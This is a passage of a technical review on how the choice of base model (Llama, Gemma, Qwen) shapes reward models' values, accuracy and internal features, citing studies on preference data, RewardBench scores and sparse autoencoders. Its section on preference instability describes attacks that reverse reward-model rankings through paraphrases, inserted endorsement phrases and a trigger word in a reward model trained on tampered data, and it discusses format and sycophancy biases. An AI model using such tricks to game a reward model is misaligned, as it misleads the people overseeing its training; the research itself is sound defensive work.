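In an exploratory extension, Christian and colleagues trained reward models on a third base, Qwen2.5 3B Instruct. These favored communion words even more strongly than the Gemma models did. On the Skywork data, the gap between Qwen and the other two bases did not narrow and, if anything, widened. The gap also remained after training on 106,000 pairs of Unified Feedback.

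If training on the same preference pairs pushes two reward models further apart, the base model must affect what each one learns from the data as well as the leanings it starts with. Preference data can't then be simply wearing those leanings down over time. The Qwen result is less clear as evidence about values. Early in training, the Qwen model's top five tokens were "Instruction", "Giving", "Learning", "Information" and "Understanding", and by the end they included "Create", "help" and "Creators". These words describe an assistant's work at least as well as human relationships, so part of the high communion score could come from words about being helpful.

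The other sign of durability comes from two reward models that Christian and colleagues did not train, the Gemma and Llama models of the GRM series. They found a striking gap between these two as well. The developer had trained them on a mixture of about 632,000 pairs, about six times as many as in Christian and colleagues' largest run, and then on Skywork's data.

GRM training differs from ordinary reward training in a way that matters here. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, start from the worry that a randomly initialised output layer can distort the base model's features as training begins. They therefore keep the unembedding next to the new output layer. Both use the same hidden states, and the loss has two parts:

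L_total = (1 − α)·L_reward + α·L_reg

L_reward is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. In the version that worked best, the second part is

L_reg = −log σ( β·log π(y⁺|x) ),

where π(y⁺|x) is the probability that the model, used as a text generator, gives to the preferred response. This term penalises hidden states that are no longer any good for producing text. The hidden states can still move, but they have to remain usable by the language model's own output layer.

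The regulariser improves accuracy, mostly on unfamiliar data. Yang and colleagues tested it with an instruction-tuned Gemma 2B as the base and 400,000 training pairs. Accuracy rose from 72.1 to 73.2 percent on held-out pairs from the same source, and from 73.4 to 79.8 percent on HHH-Alignment, a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A developer might therefore choose the regulariser for its accuracy and also preserve the base model's values along with its features.

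Christian and colleagues acknowledge that the regulariser may explain why the gap persists and call for more targeted experiments. The two GRM models also had different first-round data, so they are not a controlled pair. A cleaner test would train both base models on the same several hundred thousand pairs, with and without the regulariser. Unified Feedback would be large enough, since the biggest run so far used an eighth of it.

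### Does more preference data remove the bias?

These results may mean that inheritance is durable, so that preference training shifts a reward model's values but never fully removes the base model's influence. They may instead mean that the bias is removable and persists only because most reward models are trained on too little preference data. Christian and colleagues lean towards the first reading. They call the effect "surprisingly durable" and write that preference modeling cannot readily overcome it, though they also report that additional data narrows the gap.

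The Unified Feedback runs suggest that enough training data can remove the base model's influence, and the differences among released models are compatible with this. Skywork trained its v0.2 models on about 80,000 pairs, fewer than it took for the gap between bases to become small in the controlled runs. If that takes roughly 100,000 pairs, we would expect the Skywork models to differ.

The training also used low-rank updates and a low learning rate. The same researchers used a rate twenty times as high when they fine-tuned Gemma to answer with words of authority, as a test of their log-ratio measure. An experiment by Yang and colleagues shows why such restrictions could matter. They froze the base model and trained only a small nonlinear network on top of it. Accuracy on held-out pairs was 63.9 percent with 40,000 training pairs and 63.8 percent with 400,000. Ordinary reward models improved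 from 68.8 to 72.1 percent with the same increase, so the extra data helped only when training could alter the representations. Low-rank training falls between these cases, and full fine-tuning might close the gap between Llama and Gemma with fewer pairs.

Qwen is the best evidence that the base model's influence lasts, because it had the same data and settings as the other two. Christian and colleagues also point out that they tested only two dimensions of value. A dataset could contain many comparisons that bear on achievement and relationships, but few that bear on authority or on how a model talks about disputed questions. The gap might then close on the measured dimensions but remain on others.

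Both readings remain uncertain because of limits in the experiments. The reward models had 2 or 3 billion parameters, and nobody has repeated the runs at the sizes that developers usually deploy. Each combination of base model and data was trained only once, so there is no estimate of how much the gap would vary with the random seed. That variation may not be small, since reward models trained from one Gemma 2B model on the same data have differed substantially. The trend across four dataset sizes is more convincing than any single point, but the figure of 100,000 pairs is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

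The gap between Llama and Gemma over agency and communion looks largely removable at these sizes. The evidence doesn't support extending this to base models in general, and the Qwen runs count against it. A developer with fewer than 100,000 pairs can expect the base model to affect the result.

### Value trade-offs in the language models themselves

A separate group found a similar pattern in language models that had gone through preference training. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback, which AI models labelled for qualities such as truthfulness and instruction following, and on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which people labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained each model on each dataset twice, once with DPO, which trains the language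 model directly on preference pairs, and once with PPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses a reward model's scores. This gave eight training runs in total.

The test was about politeness. Someone has baked a cake, the speaker privately thinks that it deserves between one and five stars, and the model chooses what the speaker would say from eight remarks such as "amazing" or "not amazing". Murthy and colleagues fitted the choices to a model from cognitive science in which the probability of a remark u grows with its total utility:

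P(u) ∝ exp( α·[ ω_inf·U_inf + ω_soc·U_soc + ω_pre·U_pre ] )

U_inf measures how well the remark conveys the speaker's real opinion, U_soc how good it makes the listener feel, and U_pre how well it projects a chosen balance between honesty and kindness. The researchers estimated the three weights ω, which describe the trade-off, at regular points during training.

Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training. HH-RLHF moved both models towards kindness and UltraFeedback moved both towards informativeness, as expected from what each dataset rewards. But Qwen kept a higher weight on informativeness than Llama did with both datasets and both training methods, and the two models' profiles did not converge. Murthy and colleagues cautiously conclude that the base model may matter more than the dataset or the training method.

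The PPO runs are the one partial exception. All four ended with about the same projected balance between honesty and kindness, whereas under DPO Qwen moved almost entirely to the honest end. The PPO runs all used the same reward model, the Llama-based ArmoRM, while DPO uses no separate reward model. Sharing a reward model may have made the two families more similar on that measure, but with four runs per method this is only a possibility.

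These results concern language models' outputs, so they support the claim about reward models only by analogy. They also make it hard to assign a fixed character to a model family. Murthy and colleagues found that Qwen generally gave less weight to the listener's feelings than Llama did, but in Christian and colleagues' runs, the Qwen reward model favored communion most. The results don't contradict each other, because the models differ in size and the measures differ in almost every way, but together they don't support describing Qwen as communal in general.

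### Which base models make accurate reward models

Accuracy is easier to measure than values, and the evidence on it covers many more base models. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, using one small dataset, HelpSteer2. They tuned the learning rate separately for each base model. This is arguably fairer than giving every model the same settings, which may suit some bases better than others.

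They sorted the models into three size groups and compared each group's best reward model with the one built on Llama 3, the most common base model on the RewardBench leaderboard. Switching away from Llama raised the RewardBench score by 3 to 14 percent, and Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models consistently beat their Llama counterparts.

The full results show that these gains are in percentage points and that the largest is partly due to model size. It comes from comparing Gemma 2 2B, which scored 69.9, with Llama 3.2 1B, which scored 55.6 and has about half as many parameters. Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B are nearly equal in size, and with the Bradley-Terry loss they scored 70.5 and 56.9, a gap of 13.6 points.

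However, Ahrabian and colleagues also trained every model a second way. HelpSteer2 includes both choices between two responses and ratings of each response for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, and the second method trains the reward model to predict the ratings. With ratings, Qwen2.5 3B scored 80.8 and Llama 3.2 3B scored 77.7, so the gap between them fell from 13.6 points to 3.1. Llama 3 8B rose from 60.9 to 84.3. The researchers report overfitting and instability with the Bradley-Terry loss, and several of the scores from that method are close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Much of the large gap between families therefore seems to reflect how well each base model learns in a small and difficult training run, rather than what it could represent under better conditions.

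Ahrabian and colleagues compared the reward models' scores with the base models' results on more than thirty standard benchmarks to see whether a good base model could be picked in advance. Many correlations were 0.8 or higher, and the strongest was with ANLI, a deliberately tricky test of whether one sentence follows from another. Yet no single benchmark identified the top few models well. A regression that combined two coding tests, a toxicity test, an instruction-following test and the number of parameters did better. Its picks for the top five to ten overlapped with the actual top models 18 percent more on average.

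They also estimated what text each family was pretrained on, using the probabilities that its models assigned to 1 million documents from sources such as GitHub and Wikipedia. The estimates were most similar for Qwen 1.5, 2 and 2.5, which fits the assumption that successive models in a family share much of their pretraining text. Adding these estimates to the regression cut its average error from 3.2 to 1.7 percent. Some of that improvement could be overfitting, since the regression had about ten inputs and at most 40 models, but it is a hint that pretraining text carries information about the reward model that ordinary benchmarks don't capture.

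### Equal averages, different strengths

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder successor to the first RewardBench and reports training runs that cross base models with datasets. In five of its six domains, a reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing scores 25 percent. Items in the sixth domain, "Ties", have several correct answers, and the reward model should score all of them above all the wrong ones. The team trained 120 reward models on Skywork's 80,000 pairs, a set of 270,000 pairs from Tülu 3, or both, varying the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. Tülu 3 is the Allen Institute for AI's open recipe for turning the pretrained Llama 3.1 into an assistant, and the institute has released the model after each stage: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO and reinforcement learning (RL).

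The table gives the average score of the best run for each combination.

| Base model | Tülu pairs | Skywork pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after RL | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 |

Reward models built on Llama scored about 6 points higher than those built on Qwen when trained on either dataset alone. Training on both datasets removed the gap in average score but left differences of about 10 points in individual domains, which cancel out in the average. The Llama reward model scored 89.6 on safety and 90.7 on staying on topic, against 79.8 and 81.4 for Qwen, while Qwen led by 71.6 to 61.7 in mathematics and by 87.6 to 76.4 in Ties. The base model can therefore strongly affect which domains a reward model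 is accurate in, even when average accuracy is the same.

Malik and colleagues single out mathematics as a domain where the base model has an overwhelming effect, but their results only partly support this. They note that the 7B Qwen reward models outscored even those built on 70B Llama models. But when the training data were the Tülu pairs alone, Qwen scored 64.5 in mathematics and Llama 63.9. The domain has only 183 prompts, so even Qwen's 10-point lead after training on both datasets is about two standard errors. Safety and staying on topic have more than twice as many prompts, and the differences there are more reliable.

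Much larger datasets don't equalise the families either. After training on 26 million pairs, the *Skywork-Reward-V2* model built on Llama 3.1 8B scores 84.1 on *RewardBench 2*, and the one built on Qwen3 8B scores 78.4. Qwen no longer leads in mathematics, with 77.0 to Llama's 77.6, and Llama's biggest advantage is in following precise instructions, with 66.3 to Qwen's 50.0. At smaller sizes, the same series shows almost no difference. On one benchmark in its own report, the Llama 3.2 3B model averaged 75.3 and the Qwen3 4B model averaged 74.9. So an advantage for one family at 8 billion parameters may not hold at 3 or 4 billion.

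### Stages of one family compared with different families

A model family includes pretrained models and several kinds of assistant made from them, and the choice among these can matter as much as the choice of family. Malik and colleagues extended their comparison to pretrained models, using both datasets throughout.

| Base model | Average | Mathematics | Safety | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 64.9 | 61.2 | 82.7 | 54.1 |
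| Tülu 3 8B, after SFT | 68.2 | 57.9 | 89.8 | 60.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO | 68.7 | 62.8 | 86.0 | 64.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after RL | 68.7 | 61.7 | 86.4 | 62.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, pretrained | 68.2 | 68.3 | 83.1 | 71.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 73.3 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 87.6 |

The models in the first five rows all descend from one pretrained model, and their average scores span 7.9 points. The two pretrained models differ by 3.3 points and the two Instruct models by only 0.5, so the stage of training affects the average more than the family does. In mathematics, however, all Llama descendants score 62.8 or lower, while all Qwen models score 68.3 or higher, so changing the family affects these scores more than any kind of instruction tuning does.

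Ahrabian and colleagues found an even larger effect of training stage on the first RewardBench. With the rating method, the reward model scored 72.9 when built on pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and 84.2 when built on Tülu 3 after SFT, a difference of 11.3 points. Replacing Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the best other base model of about that size, Gemma 2 9B, raised the score by 4.9 points. Reward models built on later stages of Tülu 3 did worse, scoring 81.6 after DPO and 80.2 after RL. Malik and colleagues found only small differences among the same three stages, with no consistent direction, so the decline may be specific to the first RewardBench or due to the small training set.

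The stage also affects which text a reward model favors. Malik and colleagues had eight language models answer 977 prompts and compared how reward models from different bases ranked the answers. Each group of reward models ranked text from its own base model, or from close relatives, slightly higher than the other groups did. This preference was statistically significant and remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. The token searches could not provide this kind of evidence about whole responses. Differences between families do not fully explain the preference, because the Tülu and Llama groups share a pretrained model, yet each favors its own text.

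The choice of base model can matter a lot when a reward model trains another model. Malik and colleagues compared two reward models trained with the same data and settings, one built on the Tülu 3 SFT model and one on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used each to train the Tülu 3 SFT model with PPO. Its average score on nine tasks rose from 54.1 to 60.4 with the Tülu-based reward model, but only to 54.5 with the Llama-based one. Yet the Llama-based reward model had the higher benchmark score (72.9 against 67.9) and was better at picking the best of 16 answers. The researchers conclude that a reward model for reinforcement learning should share a lineage with the model it trains. They tested only reward models with the Tülu tokenizer, so it is unclear whether one from another family would do even worse.

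Anyone comparing a Llama reward model with a Gemma reward model has to make sure both were built from models at the same stage of training. Christian and colleagues did this by starting from instruction-tuned versions of both.

### Which experiments looked inside the models

Nearly all of this evidence concerns outputs. Christian and colleagues saved the weights at every checkpoint but analysed only the scores. Murthy and colleagues used a model's choices among remarks to estimate the weights ω, which are parameters of a psychological theory, not quantities inside the network. Ahrabian and colleagues and Malik and colleagues measured accuracy and rankings. The frozen-base experiment of Yang and colleagues comes closer to studying internal representations, since it tests how much a small network can extract from unchanged hidden states. But the published comparison covers only one base model,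 and the experiment doesn't identify any features.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did examine hidden states, in five reward models that include the 8B Llama and Qwen models of the *Skywork-Reward-V2* series. For each model they took the final hidden states of answers that begin "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and of the same answers stated flatly. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p for hedging. They then removed that direction from every hidden state:

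h_new = h − (p·h)·p

This takes the direction's contribution, (p·h)·(w_r·p), out of the score.

All five models originally preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same wrong answer with a hedge. Removing the hedging direction reduced this bias in all of them. So a Llama and a Qwen reward model trained on the same data both represent hedging, at least roughly, as a direction that lowers their scores. The same method did not work for sycophancy, the tendency to reward agreement with the user, so a single direction is probably too simple a description of it. Fein and colleagues built a separate probe for each model and did not match the directions across models, which leaves open whether the Llama and Qwen directions respond to the same things in other kinds of text.

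## Features found inside reward models with sparse autoencoders

Fein and colleagues chose a property and then looked for its direction. With sparse autoencoders (SAEs), researchers first learn a dictionary of directions, called features, and then find out what each one responds to. If researchers could apply the same dictionary to a Llama and a Qwen reward model, they could check directly whether the two models use the same features. So far, they have shared a dictionary among reward models only within the Llama family.

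### Two ways to get a dictionary

Ready-made dictionaries exist for some popular language models. Llama Scope covers every layer of the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, with up to 131,072 features per layer, and Gemma Scope covers Gemma 2 models. Reward training does not change the width of the hidden states, so a researcher can run a Llama Scope dictionary on any reward model that started from Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers can instead train a new dictionary on the reward model's own activations.

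A base-model dictionary is better for finding inherited features, because it contains only features that the base model had before training on preference pairs. If one of these features still activates on the same kind of text in the reward model, and removing it changes the score, then the reward model inherited the feature and uses it. Features added by reward training are harder to find with this dictionary. The reward model's activation is h = ĥ + e, where ĥ is the dictionary's reconstruction and e is the part it misses. A new feature appears partly in e, mixed with everything the dictionary already missed in the base model, and partly in ĥ, through old features that point in a similar direction.

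A sparse autoencoder trained on the reward model can learn features that are new to that model, but it doesn't show which features are new and which were inherited from the base model. If it is compared with an autoencoder trained separately on the base model, some of the differences will come from training a second autoencoder rather than from the models themselves.

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies ready-made sparse autoencoder dictionaries to finished reward models, while *SparseRM* applies them to language models that have had no reward training. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains a dictionary on a base model and then makes it part of the reward model. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) and *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) train their dictionaries on reward models.

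| Study | Base models | Source of the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B at several stages of training; Gemma 2 2B in one test | base model |
| *SparseRM* | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | base model |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3 at 3B and 8B | base model |
| Shi and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | reward model |
| *Preference Instability in Reward Models* | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and two 7B models | reward model |

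All five studies include Llama, and only one includes Qwen.

### Finding and removing format features

SteerRM is a method for reducing format bias, the tendency of reward models to score a response higher when it has Markdown headings, bold text and lists, even if the content is the same. To isolate formatting, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini answer questions in Markdown and then remove the markup without changing the wording. After filtering, they had 500 pairs of formatted and plain answers, split equally among code, mathematics, reasoning and general chat.

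They ran both versions of each answer through a reward model, used the dictionary to turn the hidden state at every token into feature strengths, and averaged each feature over the tokens. For feature j and pair i, the difference is

d_ij = z_j(Markdown version) − z_j(plain version).

A useful format feature should have a large difference on average, and a similar one in every pair. The researchers therefore computed the mean m_j and the variance v_j of these differences, rescaled both to run from 0 to 1 across all features and layers, and ranked the features by

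score_j = m_j / (v_j + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A feature with a rescaled mean of 0.8 and variance of 0.2 scores about 4, while one with a mean of 0.9 and variance of 0.9 scores about 1. The second reacts more strongly to Markdown on average but much less reliably.

SteerRM keeps the ten best features. Whenever the reward model scores a response, SteerRM encodes the hidden state at the relevant layers, sets those ten features to zero, and replaces the original hidden state with the decoded result. The reward model's weights stay the same. One of the ten features, in layer 3, responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text.

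RM-Bench tests whether a reward model scores a correct answer above an incorrect one. The correct answer has better formatting on Easy items, equal formatting on Normal items, and worse formatting on Hard items. Across six Llama-based reward models, removing the features raised average accuracy by 7.3 points on Hard items, but lowered it by 5.1 points on Easy items and 1.0 point on Normal items.

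The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy is a rough measure of how much a reward model relies on presentation. SteerRM removed 21 to 43 percent of this reliance by this measure, depending on the model, so most of it must come from other features. The gap was 34.5 points in a reward model that Malik and colleagues trained from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, and 46.9 points in one they trained from the Instruct version. Starting from a model that has already learned to write like an assistant may increase the reliance on formatting, though two models are weak evidence for this.

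SteerRM passes the whole hidden state through the dictionary, so it also discards e, the part the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The cleanest control would reconstruct the hidden state without zeroing any features, but Sun and colleagues report no accuracy for that case. A different experiment suggests that the choice of features matters. When they selected features using only 100 pairs, six of the ten stayed the same, but the gain in Hard accuracy for Skywork's reward model fell from 9.2 points to 1.4.

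### How well the base model's dictionary fits

The ten features all come from layers 0 to 9, because Sun and colleagues found that the dictionary works poorly in higher layers. In layers 0 to 9, the squared error of the reconstruction ranged from about 0.00006 to 0.004, between 34 and 50 features were active, and replacing the original hidden state with the reconstruction changed the reward by 0.65 to 1.14. For scale, the average score gap that Nadaf measured in a Skywork model of the same size was 6.4. Above layer 9, the error grew by orders of magnitude, and the number of active features and the change in reward became erratic.

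The researchers suggest that a reward model's lower layers still resemble the base model's, while its upper layers have diverged, probably because of reward training. This would be an important result about inheritance, since it would confine the base model's clearest influence to the lower third of the network. But the details in their appendix don't support it. There they describe testing one reward model, Skywork's, alongside the pretrained Llama, and report that the two closely match in error and number of active features. If the dictionary also does badly in the upper layers of the model it was trained for, its failure there in the reward model is not evidence of divergence.

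Raw error also tends to rise with depth because the vectors in the residual stream usually get longer as layers add to them. If the vectors become ten times as long and the dictionary captures the same share of them, the squared error rises a hundredfold. Even within layers 0 to 9, which the researchers consider well reconstructed, the error rises about 70-fold. Dividing it by the variance of the activations would correct for the growth in length. Longer vectors probably don't explain the erratic changes in the reward, which suggest that the reconstructions in the upper layers are poor. They may be just as poor in the base model, however.

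The close match could even mean that Skywork's reward model inherited most of its representations at every depth. But average error depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most, so reward training could change a few directions that strongly affect the reward score without noticeably raising the error.

Most of the 100 highest-ranked format features are in layers 1 to 3. It makes sense that a network would detect asterisks and heading markers early, but the search covered only layers 0 to 9, so it could not have found format features in later layers. The ranking formula may also favor early layers. Doubling a feature's activations doubles its mean difference but quadruples its variance, which lowers its score. If activations grow with depth, features in later layers would therefore tend to score lower.

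Judging an answer's quality seems to require more layers of the network than detecting its format. Zhang and colleagues built reward models from the lower layers of Llama 3.2 3B, each computing its reward from dictionary features at the last layer kept. Scores on RewardBench 2 rose from 36.2 at layer 7 to 53.6 at layer 10 and 62.5 at layer 14, then improved little. We may therefore learn a lot about sensitivity to formatting from features in the first ten layers, but much less about values.

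### The same ten features in other reward models

Sun and colleagues had found ten format features in Skywork's reward model, and they removed the same ten from the other five reward models to test whether the features are shared. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on Easy, Normal and Hard items.

| Reward model | Unchanged | Its own ten features removed | Skywork's ten features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
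| URM | 83.9 / 73.7 / 53.7 | 78.3 / 73.0 / 61.0 | 72.7 / 72.6 / 67.9 |
| QRM v2 | 87.8 / 73.4 / 47.5 | 81.1 / 71.2 / 54.9 | 75.9 / 70.0 / 56.1 |
| Malik and colleagues, from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 90.7 / 75.8 / 43.8 | 87.1 / 75.1 / 50.1 | 75.9 / 75.7 / 52.0 |
| Malik and colleagues, from pretrained Llama 3.1 8B | 85.5 / 73.3 / 51.0 | 81.3 / 71.8 / 54.4 | 72.4 / 70.1 / 52.3 |
| Tülu 3 | 91.9 / 73.8 / 33.9 | 86.4 / 73.6 / 44.2 | 54.2 / 63.4 / 62.3 |

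Removing Skywork's features raised Hard accuracy in all five models. Two of these gains were expected, because URM was built from the same Skywork reward model and QRM from its successor. The other three models are better tests. The one built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was also Skywork's starting point, gained 8.2 points on Hard items and lost almost nothing on Normal ones. The one built from the pretrained model gained only 1.3 points on Hard items and lost 3.2 on Normal ones, even though the dictionary comes from that same pretrained model.

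The effect was largest in Tülu 3, where Hard accuracy rose by 28.4 points and Easy accuracy fell by 37.7. In Skywork's own model, the same features changed those figures by 9.2 and 5.0 points. The most likely explanation, which Sun and colleagues also give, is that the models share these features but rely on them to different degrees. In terms of the three claims about families, these reward models from one family have the same features available but weight them differently. The weighting here depends on more than the number w_r·d, because a feature in layer 3 passes through almost the whole network before it reaches the output layer.

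The Tülu result also shows that the removal did more than hide the formatting. Easy accuracy ended up 8 points below Hard accuracy, which suggests that the reward model now slightly preferred plain text. If the removal had removed only information about which answer had the better formatting, accuracy on the three kinds of items should have become about equal. Normal accuracy also fell by 10 points, so the model lost some ability to judge content.

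The experiment is better evidence that reward models inherit early features from a specific pretrained model than that the shared features are architecture-level, as the researchers describe them. All six reward models have the same architecture, but they also descend from the same pretrained weights. There is no particular reason to expect a network with Llama's architecture and different weights to represent bold text along the same direction.

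Sun and colleagues also tried SteerRM on the small Gemma reward model from the GRM series. Hard accuracy rose from 39.1 to 44.8, and Normal accuracy barely changed. They used a Gemma Scope dictionary and selected a new set of ten features, so the result shows that the method works in a second family, but not whether Gemma's format features correspond to Llama's.

### Llama and Qwen reward models with their own dictionaries

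*Preference Instability in Reward Models* comes closest to comparing base model families. It studies changes to a prompt or response that should not affect which response is better. The researchers started with pairs of responses that a reward model ranked correctly and tried to reverse the ranking. In one method, GPT-4o repeatedly paraphrased the words the score was most sensitive to. In another, they added a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one, such as a statement that it is helpful and safe. A third method used a trigger word that works only on a reward model trained on tampered data.

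Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) released the study's 16 dictionaries in *SAE Checkpoints for Preference Instability Detection and Mitigation*. The dictionaries cover four layers in each of four reward models. Each has 16,384 features and was learned from about 16 million tokens of Anthropic's harmlessness conversations. Two of the reward models are the Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B versions of *Skywork-Reward-V2*. The table compares these two models on the harmlessness data, using features from layer 12.

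| Measure | Change to the pair | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct preferences reversed | paraphrase | 41.0% | 37.8% |
| | added phrases | 36.0% | 33.1% |
| Altered pairs detected from raw hidden states | paraphrase | 50.9% | 56.1% |
| | added phrases | 68.9% | 77.5% |
| Altered pairs detected from SAE features | paraphrase | 94.6% | 94.9% |
| | added phrases | 93.9% | 94.9% |
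| Preferences restored by suppressing features | paraphrase | 29.5% | 44.0% |
| | added phrases | 25.2% | 60.5% |
| Resulting loss on RewardBench 2 | paraphrase | 5.6 points | 23.4 points |
| | added phrases | 5.7 points | 25.1 points |

The two reward models are about equally easy to mislead, and a small classifier detects the altered pairs equally well in both. When Claude rather than GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, the classifier's accuracy for the Llama model fell from 94.6 to 72.5 percent, so it had partly learned GPT-4o's style. The detection figures therefore don't show that the dictionaries found a general signature of instability.

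The advantage of SAE features over raw hidden states may also come simply from when the averaging happens. The researchers averaged both over all the tokens in a response. Averaging raw hidden states blurs the differences between tokens, whereas an SAE identifies the active features at each token before averaging. Testing a randomly initialised encoder with the same design would show how much of the advantage comes from this order of operations.

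Suppressing features had sharply different effects depending on the base model. The researchers picked the 200 features whose activity rose most in altered responses and suppressed them almost completely. This restored more preferences in the Qwen model, but it also reduced that model's general accuracy about four times as much.

The pattern of losses suggests that the gap between the Qwen and Llama models does not come from a family difference in how much reward models depend on these features. The researchers selected separate features for each type of change and repeated the whole procedure on a dataset about truthfulness, yet the Qwen model lost between 23 and 25 points every time, and the Llama model between 5 and 7. If the suppressed features were responsible, the loss should vary with the selection. In every run, as in SteerRM, a reconstruction replaces the original hidden state, which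 may explain the losses.

The losses in individual domains support the same conclusion. After the paraphrase intervention, the Qwen model's accuracy fell from 96.4 to 59.4 percent at spotting off-topic answers and from 73.2 to 37.2 percent in mathematics, but rose slightly in safety, from 92.0 to 93.1 percent. The researchers had trained the dictionaries on text about safety. They also tested a method that adds a learned correction to the final score without changing the hidden state, and the Qwen model then lost at most 0.4 points on the harmlessness data. The difference between Llama and Qwen therefore probably reflects how well two small dictionaries reconstruct unfamiliar text. The models also differ in size by a factor of two, which is another reason not to attribute the difference to family.

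The study doesn't match features across models, so feature 500 in the Llama dictionary has no relation to feature 500 in the Qwen one. The two reward models could have similar detection rates whether their unstable features are the same or completely different.

### Controls with random features

Finding that certain features predict or change a score is more informative if random features do not do the same. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* includes this control for the reward model with tampered training data. Suppressing the selected features restored 95.1 percent of the preferences that the trigger word had reversed, compared with 14.1 percent for 200 random features. For added phrases, the figures were 50.4 and 27.0 percent. For paraphrases, the selected features did barely better than random ones, at 35.4 and 34.8 percent.

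*SparseRM* has a similar control. It selects 128 features that are active more often in preferred responses and 128 that are active more often in rejected ones. It then measures how far the last token's hidden state points along each of these directions and trains a small scoring network on the resulting 256 numbers, keeping the language model frozen. With Gemma 2 9B, accuracy was 94.4 percent on a safety dataset, 90.2 percent on adversarial prompts and 93.6 percent on questions about truthfulness. In the control, which used random directions instead, accuracy was 93.0, 88.0 and 90.7 percent.

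Like Huo and colleagues' probes, this is good evidence that hidden states already separate better from worse responses before reward training. It is much weaker evidence that the selected features are the ones that matter, because almost any 256 directions contain the same information.

Zhang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from halfway through a Llama model, removed all the later layers, and computed the reward score as a weighted sum of the feature strengths. Each feature's contribution to the score is therefore its strength multiplied by its weight. For example, a feature for calculations and programming has a weight of +0.00080, and one for harmful or illegal advice has a weight of −0.00088.

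The version built from the lower half of an 8B Llama scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2. Replacing the pretrained dictionary with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4. The features learned from the base model evidently help, but a reward model can achieve most of this score without them.

This design only partly preserves the base model's features. Zhang and colleagues froze the dictionary's encoder but trained the layers below it on Skywork's 80,000 preference pairs, so those layers could learn to activate an old feature in response to different text. GPT-4o then labelled the features from examples collected after this training, so the labels describe what the features do in the finished reward model. Finding out whether the features' meaning had changed would require comparing these labels with labels from the base model.

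### Labels, length and the choice of text

Labels are a weak point in this kind of research, because a language model usually writes them after reading a handful of examples. One of the format features in *SteerRM* has the label "references to data structures and functions used in programming", but what its examples have in common is the asterisks or underscores used for emphasis. Shi and colleagues provide a stranger case. To find safety features, they add up each feature's activity over the last tokens of sentences, giving a total h⁺ for all the preferred responses in a dataset and h⁻ for the rejected ones, and compute

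s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. A positive s means that the feature is more active in preferred responses. The top-ranked feature has s = 0.59, yet GPT-4o describes it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful or discriminatory material. In a dataset where people prefer the safer response, such a feature should have a negative score. Perhaps it really responds to answers that name a harm in order to refuse a request. Anyone matching features between a Llama and a Gemma reward model by their labels would run into errors like these.

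Under the same formula, a feature that tracks length can appear to track quality. Suppose a feature is equally active in every sentence, and preferred responses average ten sentences while rejected ones average six. With a typical total activity, so that C equals h⁺ + h⁻, its score is (10 − 6) / (16 + 16) = 0.125, although it has nothing to do with safety. Shi and colleagues reduce this risk by having GPT-4o rate the highest-scoring features and keeping only the 32 with the top rating for relevance to safety. These features do seem to capture something real about the data. When the researchers used them to remove the 4 percent of training pairs that looked least useful for safety, the 1B reward model's safety score rose from 92.3 to 94.2, compared with 93.0 when they removed pairs at random.

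A dictionary's features also depend on the text used to train it, even when the base model is the same. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models from Llama 3.2 1B on two datasets, PRISM and Community. They trained 25 models per dataset, each on a different subset, to compare how well the models ranked a pair when it was in the training data and when it was not. The models have memorised a pair if they rank it correctly only after training on it.

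They then trained a dictionary of just 32 features on the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' representations in the language model the reward models started from. In PRISM, the features associated with memorised pairs described very short preferred answers, sometimes a single word. This makes sense if the reward models had learned that longer is usually better and had to memorise the exceptions. In Community, the features mostly concerned formatting, references and topic, and distinguished memorised pairs much less clearly. The researchers think this is because all the responses in a Community comparison come from the same language model, while PRISM includes responses from 21 models.

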